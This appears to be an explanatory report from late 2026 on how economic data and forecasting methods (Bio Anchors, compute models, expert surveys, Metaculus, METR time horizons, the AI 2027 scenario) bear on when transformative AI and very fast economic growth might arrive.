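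Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. However, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. The number of hours or tasks is a better indicator of a transition than the share of firms using AI, because growth in the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues depends on how much of the suitable work people do with AI. Firms would therefore have to move quickly from using AI in a few functions to using it in most of them.

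### Jobs and pay of exposed workers

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI can do many of its tasks. Employers can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff, so AI should affect young workers in exposed occupations first.

The best-known evidence is a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which compares young workers to canaries in a coal mine. Using payroll records, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19 per cent, although its title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Karger and colleagues explain that pay in the exposed jobs rose while employment fell. Firms may have been employing fewer but more experienced people in these jobs instead of replacing everyone.

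Karger and colleagues also review studies that question whether AI is responsible. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If firms that do not use AI have cut junior jobs just as much, weaker demand or another change in the labour market may be the cause. This objection is serious but not conclusive, because a firm might stop hiring juniors if it expects to use AI soon or has lost business to competitors that already do.

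Two further studies find little effect on the labour market as a whole. Steven Davis found in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than in the rest of the US economy since late 2022, but that wages in those sectors had not fallen. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. These results are compatible with the Stanford study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force.

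Recent official data show no wave of job losses. Job openings rose to 7.52 million in September and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefit in late November were at a 57-year low.

On a path to 10 per cent growth, the effect would soon spread beyond beginners. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment falls by about 4 per cent by 2030 in Anthropic's substantial scenario and by more than 20 per cent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario's inputs imply that AI would be doing about a tenth of all cognitive work on its own by the start of 2028. By then, employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations should also be falling, as should their pay relative to other people's. To attribute these declines to AI, researchers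 would want to see larger ones at firms that use more of it.

### Faster work without much more output

A worker who finishes a task sooner does not necessarily produce more for the economy. Software is a useful test because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In research that the MIT Sloan School of Management described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

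This is what one would expect if the other work needed for a release is a weak link. Someone has to decide what to build, check the code, test it and fix what fails. Suppose that writing code accounts for a share *w* of the effort, and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other tasks is 0.5. If AI multiplies coding by 2.8 and everything else stays the same, releases rise by a factor of

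1 ÷ (*w*/2.8 + 1 − *w*)

A rise of 30 per cent implies that *w* is about 0.36. On these assumptions, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 56 per cent, unless AI also sped up the other tasks or programmers moved to them. Downloads have not risen similarly, which suggests a second limit. People may not want much more software of the kind that programmers are now releasing.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is similar to Anthropic's modest scenario, in which AI makes GDP 1.6 per cent larger by 2030. Executives may underestimate AI's progress, but they know about obstacles in their own firms that outsiders miss.

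### Productivity, the labour share and GDP

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should grow faster once many firms produce more with the same staff. Productivity in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent.

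That quarterly figure is likely to be revised up. The Tribune reported it on 5 November, before statisticians raised their estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. If the whole GDP revision came from businesses and their staff worked no more hours than first estimated, productivity growth would be nearly 5 per cent for the quarter but still only about 2.4 per cent over the year. Quarterly productivity figures are too erratic to show a change of trend on their own.

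The longer comparison is more informative. American productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. But the earlier period was weak, much of the improvement came before firms used generative AI widely, and productivity grew faster than 2.2 per cent a year for most of the 1950s and 1960s. On the extreme path, productivity growth would have to exceed 5 per cent over the whole of 2027.

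Total factor productivity (TFP) would be better evidence than labour productivity, which an investment boom can raise without any improvement in how firms use AI. But the official TFP figures come out only once a year. The latest estimates put TFP growth at about 1 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent would be notable, though still well short of the 4 per cent or more that 10 per cent economic growth requires.

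The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, should fall if AI replaces workers faster than new tasks for people appear. It was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. Over the past year, output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent and real hourly pay by 1.0 per cent.

The record low in the US labour share continues a decline that began around 2000, long before generative AI. Economists have attributed the earlier decline to trade, the market power of large firms and older kinds of automation, among other causes. The official figure covers only businesses outside farming, so its level cannot be compared with the 60 per cent from which the Anthropic scenarios start. The speed of change is more useful, because the labour share falls by about 4 percentage points a year on average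 in the extreme scenario but by less than 0.2 points a year in the modest one.

GDP comes last, and it grew at 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, its fastest rate for three years. Statisticians also measure the economy by adding up incomes, such as wages and profits, instead of spending. The two totals should in principle be equal, and real income grew at 4.4 per cent, so the strong quarter is unlikely to be an error in one set of records. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending, investment in AI infrastructure and software.

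AI may also have raised growth through the stock market. Khaleej Times reports that consumer spending grew at a 4.2 per cent rate, mostly because richer households had gained from rising share prices before technology shares fell. This kind of growth depends on investors' optimism about AI. It can happen without any firm becoming more productive, and it could reverse quickly.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

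The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking at such indicators together. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he considered two ways information technology could make growth accelerate without limit. Consumers might spend a rising share of their income on information products, whose productivity grows very fast, until those products dominated the economy. Or computers and other capital might replace labour so well that investment could raise output without diminishing returns.

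In both cases, the elasticity of substitution must be above one, so that computing takes a larger share of spending as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus worked out which trends economic data should then show. Two of them pointed towards a singularity and the others did not.

| Trend that should appear | Nordhaus's finding | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products with fast productivity growth | No | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, but equals only 0.4% of US GDP |
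| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Weak sign: 2.2% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Stronger: labour share at its lowest since 1947 |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | Stronger: investment in it is growing at 37% a year |
| Capital grows increasingly fast relative to output | No | Possible, but three quarters of rapid investment change the total stock little |
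| Prices of capital goods fall faster | No | Unclear, because estimates of AI prices depend heavily on the adjustment for quality |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | No: real hourly pay rose by 1.0% in a year |

The last trend, accelerating wage growth, occurs in Nordhaus's model even though AI replaces workers, because output grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in labour's share of income towards zero. Other models, including Anthropic's, allow pay to fall for some workers, so slow wage growth is weaker evidence against a transition than the table suggests.

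Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the two trends that pointed towards one would, if they continued, take about a century or more to get there. Newer data strengthen those two results and make his productivity result less clearly negative. They do not overturn his conclusion, because a few years of faster investment and slightly faster productivity growth have happened before, notably in the late 1990s.

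A more basic limitation of the tests as a warning is that they extrapolate gradual trends, which AI that could suddenly do most jobs would break. Automation can also have little effect on growth until few tasks remain for people, so the productivity test might stay negative until shortly before growth accelerated. Failing the tests is good evidence that the transition had not started when Nordhaus collected his data, but it is of little use for predicting how soon it could start.

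### Can current data distinguish a modest path from an extreme one?

Current readings cannot distinguish the modest Anthropic scenario from the extreme one, because both start from the same point in mid-2026 and have barely diverged. The curves that Korinek and colleagues use imply the following shares of paid work.

| Paid work done by AI, start of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
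| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, AI's share of paid work differs by one percentage point between the modest and extreme paths. No official statistic measures that share directly, and rewording one survey question nearly doubled the Census Bureau's figure for firms' AI use. GDP doesn't help either, because growth in 2026 would differ between the paths by only about one point, well within normal year-to-year variation. The economists behind the scenarios warned Brown that other economic shocks might hide the early signs, and war, tariffs and rising interest rates are all affecting the US economy in late 2026.

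The fast growth of AI revenue and investment doesn't settle the question either. The extreme path requires both to grow quickly, but they could also do so if companies were building more data centres than their customers would ever need. The Census Bureau's figures and the executives' answers fit the modest path better, but they are only weak evidence for it, because on every path most firms would still be using AI for little of their work at this stage.

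Data for 2027 will be the first that could clearly separate the paths. GDP would grow that year by about 6 per cent on the extreme path and a little over 2 per cent on the modest one, and productivity growth should differ by a similar amount. Productivity growth of 2 per cent would therefore be strong evidence against the extreme path, unless a recession had held it down. Productivity growth of 5 per cent would be hard to explain without AI, particularly if it was fastest in the industries that use AI most.

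## How are arrival dates for transformative AI forecast?

The economic data of late 2026 fit both a slow and a fast path to transformative AI, so any arrival date has to be a forecast. Forecasters have estimated when developers will be able to afford enough computing power, extended the long-run trend in world output, and collected the judgements of experts and of amateurs with good forecasting records. Their dates run from the late 2020s to the next century. Most have moved earlier since 2020, but they refer to different events, and none of the methods has a track record of predicting transformative AI.

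### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, was the best-known forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra treated computation as the main obstacle and worked out when a developer could afford enough of it. She began with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, which she used as a guide to the size of a transformative AI model. Training such a model would then take

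operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while a scientific experiment may take weeks. Suppose a brain-sized model performs 10^15 operations per second and needs 10^14 examples. Training takes 10^29 operations if each example lasts one second, and 10^35 if each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

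Cotra then projected what developers could afford. Companies spend more each year, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying the three trends gives the growth of effective computation, and the waiting time is

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Computation needed | Multiple of GPT-3's | Date if effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year | Date if it grows 10.7-fold a year |
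|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 10^6 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10^32 | 10^9 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10^35 | 10^12 | 2042 | 2032 |

Cotra expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was about 10.7-fold, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she had assumed. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She said she had researched this part of the forecast least. Correcting the algorithm estimate alone raises yearly growth to 8.3-fold and moves the last date in the middle column from 2042 to 2033.

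Cotra's own median was about 2050, later than any date in the table, because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast. Once spending levels off, effective compute grows only through cheaper chips and better algorithms, and by her figures each further tenfold increase takes more than four years instead of less than two.

That explains why sources disagree about how much the brain estimates matter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that modest changes to the estimates can shift the date by decades. The retrospective finds that the estimates hardly matter. If a model needs 1,000 times more computation, it would arrive about three years later at the actual growth rate, but 13 years later once spending has stopped growing.

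Cotra combined several estimates of the computation needed, including one based on all the computation animal brains have performed over evolutionary history. But she used single values for the growth rates, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this made the forecast overconfident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect.

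Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had a more basic objection, because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared so far, and progress has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late a forecast now looks right. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms and defends the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. Even those limits assume that AI research continues, since Cotra did not model regulation or anything else that might halt it.

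Ajeya Cotra has since moved her forecast to earlier dates. In 2022 she put the chance of transformative AI at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reason was that automating most of AI research, rather than science in general, might be enough to set off very rapid progress. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, a 2026 interview, she expects AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task to arrive in the early 2030s. That is a different milestone, so the date is not directly comparable with her earlier ones.

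### Adding investment and automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model keeps Cotra's approach to estimating the computation needed but lets progress speed up along the way. As AI takes over more tasks, it becomes more valuable, so companies invest more in chips and training. AI also does a growing share of the research that makes chips cheaper and algorithms better.

To see the effect on dates, suppose that effective computation has to rise by a factor of 10^12 and grows 3.6-fold a year. That takes about 22 years. If help from AI doubles the pace after the first six factors of ten, the remaining six take 5.4 years instead of 10.8, and the total falls to about 16 years.

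According to the retrospective, the feedback in Davidson's model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data on actual spending, chips and algorithms, and got 2030. He corrected the speed of progress but did not test whether a brain's worth of computation is enough, so his result is weaker evidence for 2030 than it first appears. Sarma and colleagues say the results depend mostly on how quickly and completely AI can automate research tasks, which nobody knows. They found no systematic independent replication of Cotra's model or Davidson's.

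Epoch AI's GATE, from 2025, connects the same kind of calculation to a model of the whole economy. As effective computation grows, AI can perform more tasks, which raises output. Investors divide that output between consumption, chips, research and other capital, and their choices determine how much computation is available next. GATE therefore produces a path for GDP as well as a date for full automation. The computation needed for full automation is still an input that users can change, so GATE is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a single date.

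### Extending the history of world output

Another approach ignores how AI works and extrapolates growth itself. David Roodman, a colleague of Cotra and Davidson, fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. In his curve, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which implies that

growth rate = constant ÷ years remaining until the end date

Davidson reports that Roodman's curve reaches infinite output by 2047, its end date. Infinite output is not a realistic prediction, but the curve can be compared with actual growth in the years before then. World growth first passed 0.3 per cent around 1400, 647 years before the end date, so the constant is about 194 (0.3 × 647) if growth is in per cent.

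| Year | Growth on this rough version of the curve | Actual world growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2.4% | about 5% |
| 2026 | 9% | about 3% |
| 2028 | 10% | |
| 2040 | 28% | |

In the 1960s the world economy grew faster than the curve predicted. The growth rate should then have almost quadrupled by 2026, but it fell by nearly half. This is strong evidence against the curve's date, because the curve depends on growth speeding up as output rises. Output has risen several times over since 1960, and growth has slowed.

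Davidson's account of history would predict the slowdown, because the old feedback loop depended on population growth, which peaked worldwide in the 1960s. AI might restore the loop, but the date would then depend on when AI could replace workers, and data from before AI contain no information about that.

Even without the slowdown, the precise year would depend on the choice of formula. Ord gives an example in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output instead of a power of it. Output then never becomes infinite, so there is no end date. Curves from the two formulas could look similar over the historical data but give completely different values for the 2040s.

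### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

The remaining forecasts come from asking people. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 2060. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance of reaching it by 2027, as O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*.

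| Forecast | What must happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | Unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | The same, for every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
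| Metaculus, "general AI system" (2026) | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on set tests of knowledge and programming | 2032 |

The first two rows show how much a question's wording affects the forecast. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than the first milestone, yet its median date is 69 years later. The date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the previous survey, but the contradiction remains. Respondents may imagine routine work when they read "tasks" and think of surgeons or nurses when they read "occupations".

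Sarma and colleagues say the gap arises partly because the occupations question requires deployment. But for both questions, the survey told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. The review also describes the tasks question inconsistently. One chapter describes it as covering "most human professions", a weaker wording from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Language models drafted most of the review's text and its human authors checked it, but its definitions still need to be read carefully.

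Sarma and colleagues report that even when the milestone is the same, the wording of the question can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. The change in a survey's forecast over time, with the wording held constant, is therefore more reliable than the date itself. In this case, the forecast moved 13 years earlier within a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its latest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and the median date if it does was 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a forecaster who gives that an 80 per cent chance and names 2050 as the median date sees only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

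Metaculus gives much earlier dates. Its median for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues, while Sarma and colleagues give about 2070 and 2033. By July 2026 the median was October 2032. The median for a separate question on "weakly general AI", which requires no robotics and has easier tests, was August 2028.

Metaculus has to choose events that someone can verify, so its questions are narrower than most ideas of AGI. A system could pass every test in the table and still be unable to run a project for a month. The narrower questions probably explain some of the gap between 2032 and 2050, but the respondents also differ. Metaculus users choose to take part, and many follow AI closely. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar selection effect in surveys, because researchers who are optimistic about AI are more likely to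 work on it.

### How past forecasts have turned out

Early predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and the outcome is still open.

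Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in 2015 that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. Their data were limited, but the pattern suggests that many dates reflected a feeling that AGI would arrive within the forecaster's career more than any calculation. Recent forecasts break the pattern because the expected wait has been shrinking. Among Metaculus users, it fell from about 42 years in 2020 to about six in 2026.

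Forecasts of particular abilities have more often been too slow. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on four AI benchmarks, and by the following year AI systems had done far better than expected on two of them, a mathematics test and a test of general knowledge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best figure then was about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

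Her errors have gone in both directions. Her December 2024 forecasts for the end of 2025 were too optimistic about nearly every benchmark but too pessimistic about the revenue of the leading AI companies. She expected that revenue to reach $17 billion a year, and it reached about $30 billion. Her record therefore doesn't justify moving every forecast of AI progress earlier.

Past forecasts provide little direct evidence about how well people can predict transformative AI. Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on settled questions, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. But those questions mostly concerned familiar kinds of event and looked ahead only months or a few years. In one tournament on catastrophic risks, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of discussion, and no result will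 soon show which group was right.

Forecasts from surveys, prediction platforms and computation models have all moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from this and call the methods independent, which overstates the agreement because Metaculus users read the surveys and the models, and everyone saw the same new AI systems. The shared shift is good evidence that AI has improved faster than people expected, but weaker evidence that 2032 is a better guess than 2040.

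### Three groups of experts

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how AI will progress and how the economy will respond. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups.

Scaling maximalists expect today's methods to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with more computation and growing help from AI in research. The AI Futures Project is close to this view. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters give median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs important new ideas before it can produce AGI. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later.

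Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect its economic effects only in the 2040s or later, because of obstacles such as regulation and the cost of reorganising firms. Electrification is one precedent, as productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

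Evidence about AI's abilities, such as a new benchmark result, would help to decide between the first two groups. The economic sceptics would change their views much more in response to evidence about adoption.

### From a capability date to a growth date

Cotra's 2040, the survey's 2047 and Metaculus's 2032 are dates for different events, so their average would not be a forecast of any particular event. It is better to choose one event, usually the arrival of a given AI capability, adjust each forecast to that definition, and then add the time that later events would take. Each step needs a range of estimates, because the uncertainties are large and lopsided.

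The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose AI able to do most cognitive work has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in each of 2030, 2035 and 2050, and a 10 per cent chance of not arriving this century. If it arrives, there is a 40 per cent chance that wide use follows after 5 years, a 30 per cent chance that it follows after 10, and a 30 per cent chance that it follows after 20. Wide use then has a 60 per cent chance of raising growth to 10 per cent straight away; otherwise, growth never reaches that rate.

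| By the end of | AI is capable | AI is widely used | Growth has reached 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2035 | 60% | 12% | 7% |
| 2040 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 2050 | 90% | 51% | 31% |
| 2060 | 90% | 81% | 49% |
| 2070 | 90% | 90% | 54% |

For example, the 33 per cent chance of wide use by 2040 is the sum of three cases: capability in 2030 followed by a delay of 5 years (0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent), capability in 2030 followed by a delay of 10 years (9 per cent), and capability in 2035 followed by a delay of 5 years (12 per cent).

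The table gives 2050 as the median date for wide use, five years later than the sum of the median date for capability (2035) and the median delay (10 years). Medians do not simply add up when some of the possibilities lie far in the future. The median date for 10 per cent growth is later still, at 2070, because in many cases growth never reaches that level. Someone with these beliefs would think it more likely than not that very capable AI will exist by 2035, but would give 10 per cent growth by that year only a 7 per cent chance.

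The example treats the delay as independent of the capability date, which may be wrong. If capable AI arrives late, firms will have had longer to prepare, and the delay should be shorter. Better AI may also arrive before the first capable systems have spread. *My AI Opinions*, also on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50 per cent chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs from AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. The blogger expects this gap to be shorter than the time the earlier systems take to spread. In that case, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the delay, because the better AI could help firms to reorganise, and factory owners in 1900 had no such help coming.

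## How strong is the case for 2027 or 2028?

There is a good case that AI will complete month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028. The case that it will do AI research without people by then is weaker, and the case for 10 per cent growth is very weak. People who expect transformative AI this early usually reason in four steps:

1. The tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every few months.
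2. AI that can complete month-long tasks can do most AI research.
3. Automated research makes AI improve much faster.
4. The economy quickly adopts the better AI that results.

### What a time horizon measures

The evidence on task length comes mainly from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

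METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*k*)

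where *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the chance is one half. That is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon describes how hard a task AI can do, measured by how long the task takes people rather than how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same task.

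### When would AI complete a month of work?

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and put its 50 per cent horizon at "at least 16 hours". Its 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, reaching a month takes

*D* × log₂(167 ÷ present horizon)

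months. Seven months is the long-run doubling time, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to four months in 2024.

| Starting point in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Date with 4-month doublings | Date with 7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes, at 80% success | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

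The required reliability affects the date about as much as the doubling time does. Mythos's 50 per cent horizon is about five times its 80 per cent horizon. If that ratio holds, an AI system that completes half of all month-long tasks will be 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 32 hours or less.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model cannot do to find the upper limit of its abilities, and that the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest tasks. That is why the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was so uncertain.

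METR has since added harder tasks. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

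Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recently used Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores to estimate that the most powerful models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50 per cent success. Starting from 16 hours in March, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would reach 35 hours by November, and one that doubled every four months would reach 64, so his estimate fits the slower trend better. However, he converted his figure from other benchmarks, and Mythos's real horizon in March may have been longer than 16 hours.

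### How wrong could the trend be?

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move the dates in the table by about five months if horizons double every four months, or about eight months if they double every seven. METR may also have used more skilled people for its harder tasks. That bias could change the doubling time, and it remains untested.

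Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder for AI to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This makes some past progress look faster than it was. The best horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, mostly within the easy range. But the easy range cannot explain the more recent rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which took 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's real horizon was only 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, the doubling time was under five months.

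A more basic criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer can score all of them, none requires working with others, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work. These differences do little to undermine the claim that AI is improving quickly at well-specified software tasks, but they make it much harder to infer from a horizon whether AI could do someone's job.

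### AI 2027 and its authors' later dates

The best-known forecast based on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company has AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027. The company uses this AI to automate its research, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost every kind of thinking. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later.

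AI 2027 used two methods to estimate when programming would be automated. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. The other forecast when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the abilities those tests leave out.

The extrapolation gave early dates partly because it allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before. If every doubling is 10 per cent quicker than the last, an unlimited number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first. Starting from a four-month doubling, AI would pass every horizon within 40 months, so the length of task required hardly affects the forecast date. METR found that steady exponential growth fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also accelerates towards a fixed date. This is evidence against assuming such acceleration, though AI contributed little to AI research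 in those years.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, automated programming would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028 rather than March 2027.

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In early 2026 they moved them earlier by about a year and a half, to medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for fully automated coding.

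Later evidence on the scenario is mixed. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that under the scenario's fast version, AI should already complete software tasks that take people months. Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours, well short of that. But the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that the speed-up AI gives to research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both can be true if AI helps human researchers more than its ability to work alone would suggest.

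### Are long tasks enough for AI research?

This is the weakest step in the argument about capability. A researcher has to choose a question, judge whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, and decide when to give up. No test can quickly score those decisions. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

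METR tested some of this judgement in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is the kind of research METR does itself, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

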